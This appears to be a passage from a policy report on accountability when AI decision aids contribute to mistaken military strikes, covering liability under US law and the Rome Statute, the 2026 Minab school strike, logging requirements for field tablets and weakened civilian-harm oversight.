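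| Person | American military law | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Possible homicide charge if his belief that the man was a threat was careless | Liable if he meant to attack a civilian |
| Team leader | Derelict if he skipped a check that his orders required | Liable if he knew or should have known that his men were committing a crime and did not act |
| Approving commander | Derelict if he ignored a known fault or a required confirmation | The same test as for the team leader |
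| Intelligence analyst | Derelict if checking the base rate was his job | Liable if he meant to help a crime |
| Developer | Usually outside the code, unless working with troops in the field | Liable if he meant to help a crime |
| Acquisition official | Derelict, if in uniform, for withholding a warning he had a duty to pass on | Liable if he meant to help a crime |

None of the six meant to harm a civilian, so probably none of them would be criminally liable under the Rome Statute. The operator had a second to judge a long object rising in the dark, and a court might well find his mistake reasonable. The others face more legal risk under American law, but only if an order, a regulation or their training gave them the duty they neglected. It is difficult to punish an analyst for not checking base rates if the command never told its analysts to check them.

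The Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) also protects military suppliers from lawsuits over designs the government approved, provided that the product met the specification and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew about but the government did not. The developer in this example probably kept that protection by warning the official, whereas a company that hid the fault could lose it.

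In October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship supporting American and Afghan special operations troops attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The aircraft's data link had failed, and its targeting system first pointed the crew to an empty field. They then chose the nearest large building that fitted a spoken description. US Central Command disciplined 16 people through reprimands, removal from command and other administrative measures, but nobody faced criminal charges. Central Command argued that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

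### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fully foresee or control what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought it would be unfair to blame an attack on a programmer who could not predict it or a commander who did not control it, and that it makes no sense to punish a machine.

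The usual reply is that commanders are already held responsible for what their forces do, even though they can't know exactly what will happen when they send out young soldiers or fire inaccurate shells.

This reply is right about military responsibility in the broad sense but weaker as criminal law. A commander can lose his post for a unit's failure even if he committed no crime, and his country owes reparation for its forces' violations whoever was to blame. But command responsibility in the Rome Statute applies only when subordinates commit a crime, and software cannot commit one. If the operator made an honest mistake, his commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander broke a duty of his own, for example by approving a tool he knew nobody had tested.

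Wood and colleagues argue that objections to one kind of military AI do not always carry over to another, and that applies here. The weapon Sparrow discussed chose its own target, but a person using a decision aid makes the choice, so in principle there is always someone to question. The practical difficulty is that several people may each have made a small mistake that looks forgivable by itself. Investigators described the causes of the Kabul strike in similar terms, although software was not to blame in that case.

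### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The strike was planned at a large headquarters and was not a special operations raid, but it is the most important recent case of a deadly mistake in which AI may have played a part.

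The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by mid-October. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, relies on unnamed officials who took part in the inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the two, and a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification went into the Maven Smart System with the other proposed targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

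The officials said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes the software, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

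This comes closer to a real responsibility gap than Sparrow's weapon does, because each side thought checking the age of the data was the other's job. Suppose six people review a list of 1,000 targets, ten of them wrong, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of noticing any given error. Together they would catch about 74 per cent of the errors and miss two or three. If five of them assume the software has already checked, only one is checking, and about eight wrong targets stay on the list.

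How much AI contributed is still uncertain. The bad record existed without it, and a person compiling the list by hand might have copied the same entry. But Maven cut much of the work of preparing such lists from hours to minutes, while planners rushed to prepare more than 1,000 strikes for the first 24 hours. With more time, someone might have looked at the football pitch. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting does not establish that AI decided to attack the school, and that Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept the final authority. The officials' account is not an official finding, but it is moderate evidence that over-reliance was one of several causes.

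Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The feature could prevent another mistake like the one at Minab, but it also gives staff more reason to assume that the software does the checking for them.

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission believed that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This differs from the officials' account of an outdated classification, but both accounts describe a failure to verify. Neither that article nor Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* mentions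 any finding about AI. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it.

The mission reasoned that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule requires more, as did Central Command's view after Kunduz. If recklessness is enough, a commander who has read that a decision aid is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and attacks without checking could be criminally liable. A commander who never asked for tests would not know the error rate, and might avoid liability unless the law also treats his failure to ask as a fault.

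By then, no official inquiry had publicly established that AI caused or contributed to a mistaken strike or raid in 2025 or 2026. For special operations raids, no unofficial account is as detailed as the one for Minab.

### What a tablet should record

To reconstruct the tablet's part in the farmer's death, investigators would need the data it processed, the model's version and settings, what the screen showed, the time, and how the operator responded. They cannot rerun the model without knowing its version. If they have no record of the screen, they may know that the model gave the shovel a 55 per cent chance of being a rifle, but not that the operator saw only the word "rifle".

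Field devices can lose all of this evidence in ordinary use. A full memory card overwrites its oldest files, an update replaces the model, and a drone may crash with the original video on board. A tablet that erases itself to keep secrets from an adversary also destroys the evidence. People can also delete records deliberately. In 2022 the BBC reported that staff at British special forces headquarters had permanently deleted an unknown amount of data from a server before military police arrived to examine it during an investigation of killings in Afghanistan. Senior officials' habits can also cause records to be lost. In a report on Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) pointed to its earlier call for better training of senior officials in using electronic devices, partly to meet record-keeping rules.

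A minimal log would be small. Suppose the tablet shows 500 alerts in a night and the leader makes 20 decisions with its help.

| Record | Size of each | Total for the night | Time to send at 256 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 text entries (time, model version, settings, age of data, output, response) | 1 KB | 0.5 MB | 16 s |
| 500 cropped pictures | 20 KB | 10 MB | 5 min |
| 20 images of the screen at the moment of decision | 200 KB | 4 MB | 2 min |
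| Total | | 14.5 MB | 7.5 min |

A 128-gigabyte card could hold nearly 9,000 such nights. It could also hold about nine nights of original drone video, at six hours a night, so the device would not need to overwrite the video before the team returned. Headquarters would have to keep a copy of every model version it issued. If models retrained themselves in the field, each tablet would have to save its own versions.

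Engineers can preserve the log and still keep it secret. The tablet could encrypt each entry so that only headquarters could decrypt it. An adversary who captured the tablet could not read the log, so the tablet would not have to erase it. The tablet could also compute a 32-byte digital fingerprint of the whole log and send it whenever it had a link. Sending the fingerprint takes about a thousandth of a second. The fingerprint cannot restore a lost log, but it would reveal later tampering, because an edited log would no longer match it.

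Leaders who know their decisions are logged may accept software advice they doubt. If they reject the advice and turn out to be wrong, the log clearly shows that they overruled it, but if they follow bad advice, they can blame the software. Investigators could reduce this pressure by questioning acceptances as closely as rejections, and by remembering that the log does not record what the leader saw firsthand.

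### Why special operations are harder to investigate

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to scrutiny. A family that asks why soldiers killed a farmer may not learn which unit came, and an investigator may lack clearance to know which source led the soldiers there. Some secrecy is necessary, since the informant may still live next door. But secrecy also protects people who made mistakes, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

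Special operations troops sometimes work under intelligence authorities instead of military ones. The Navy team that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 was acting under the CIA's authority. Different congressional committees oversee such missions, and the CIA may control the records. If troops mistakenly killed a farmer on one of these missions, military investigators might never receive the tablet that ran the decision aid.

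In other missions, a partner force makes the arrest or fires the shot. If American software selected the house and local soldiers raided it, each government can say the operation was the other's. The partner may also own the only tablet taken to the building.

Few people witness a mistake by a special operations team, and most of those who do belong to the team. A dozen people who rely on one another to stay alive are reluctant to testify against a colleague, and surviving villagers may not be able to say who fired. An independent log would therefore be more valuable for such a team than for a large unit, where staff officers and neighbouring companies have their own records.

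Investigators may also need evidence that only the supplier holds. A contract can let the supplier keep the model's inner workings a trade secret, and investigators then have to ask the company to explain a failure for which it might be blamed. According to the Los Angeles Times, former senior officers with high-level clearances work for Palantir at Central Command's headquarters and keep Maven running. They would be useful witnesses, but they would have a stake in the findings. The Pentagon could avoid much of this problem by writing access for investigators into the purchase contract.

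### Congress, inspectors and the civilian-harm staff

American law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation. The term covers many operations to kill or capture people outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict, including some that partner forces carry out with American troops. Covert action instead requires a written presidential finding and is reported to the intelligence committees. A few lawmakers learn from these notices that a raid took place, but the notices do not have to explain what software informed it.

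Congress has also tried to make the Pentagon track the civilian harm it causes. Just Security traces the effort to a 2018 law that required a policy on such harm. In 2022 the department followed with an action plan of 133 steps, some of which applied to every combatant command, including SOCOM. DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the rest. The department then stopped funding a database for civilian-harm records, ended the steering committee's meetings and lost or reassigned many of the staff, although Hegseth had announced no decision to end the programme. The inspectors warned that the department might no longer comply with a policy that federal law requires. The department's policy chief rejected their call for a plan to ensure compliance.

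Bloomberg's sources said that several civilian-harm teams had shrunk by about 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's from ten to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials did not know whether one would have caught the error. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. An assistant could help one person read a hundred complaints, but it can't compare them with records that nobody keeps. The Intercept (2026) reported that, on the same day in May, the commander of the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, and inspectors noted the loss of the database.

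Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told the House Armed Services Committee that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, not from an attempt to scrap the programme. But Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) also reports that in May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring its civilian protection centre, which makes his account harder to accept. In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm, a sign of a partial reversal, and *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (Rose and Allam, 2026) suggests that the backlash may restore part of the programme.

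Other checks have weakened as well. Current and former officials cited in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) say the administration fired inspectors general and lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. The Intercept reports that Hegseth also dismissed the military's top lawyers. The DoD Office of Inspector General still works, and in May 2026 it announced an evaluation of how US Southern Command selects and attacks targets.

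The Pentagon's annual report to Congress acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in 2025. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the report left out people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. Three airstrikes in Yemen account for nearly all of the 153 deaths. Another 18 incidents were still under investigation, three of them in Somalia, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026).

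Lawmakers can apply pressure, but slowly. In June senators added a provision to a defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over the Minab investigation (ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026)). The House version would require the final report within 30 days of its completion, which gives the Pentagon a reason to keep calling the investigation unfinished. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the Pentagon was still calling it unfinished in October, months after officials considered the work nearly complete. Representative Thomas Massie has also filed impeachment charges that accuse Hegseth of, among other things, ignoring laws meant to reduce civilian casualties. Hegseth replied that his operations had been lawful and successful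 (Canal 12's *Buscan juicio político contra secretario de defensa de Estados Unidos*).

### Australia's inquiry into its special forces

Australia investigated its special forces more independently. Cooper ordered the inquiry into a strike by his own command, whereas Australia's military inspector general, who is outside the chain of command, appointed a judge, Paul Brereton. Brereton's team could compel soldiers to answer questions, and it interviewed more than 400 people over four years. In 2020 it reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. The government published a redacted version of the report and set up a separate office to investigate crimes. The office's first murder charge came in 2023, more than a decade after the killing.

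Brereton was investigating alleged deliberate killings rather than software mistakes, but one of his findings is directly relevant to AI. Some soldiers had placed weapons or radios beside bodies before photographing them, so that the dead looked like fighters. A model trained on those photographs and reports would have learned from false labels. Checking the files later would not have revealed that the labels were false, but a log of what the cameras recorded before the shooting might have.

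### The Red Cross, the UN and other governments

International negotiations have concentrated on autonomous weapons. In 2021 the ICRC called for binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It has not asked for a similar ban on decision aids. It says they should support human judgement without replacing it, and that the people who plan and approve attacks keep their legal duties whatever the software recommends. For the hillside team, this means investigators can consider the fact that the tablet identified a rifle, but that fact does not by itself excuse the mistake.

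In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has pressed for a treaty, but only on autonomous weapons. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient even for those weapons. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the governments present signed a declaration of principles, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

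The American-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) deals with decision aids more directly. The more than 50 governments that have endorsed it commit to training users to resist automation bias and to documenting military AI in a way their own defence staff can audit. A tablet's log would fit the documentation commitment well, but the declaration is voluntary and gives outsiders no right to see the log.
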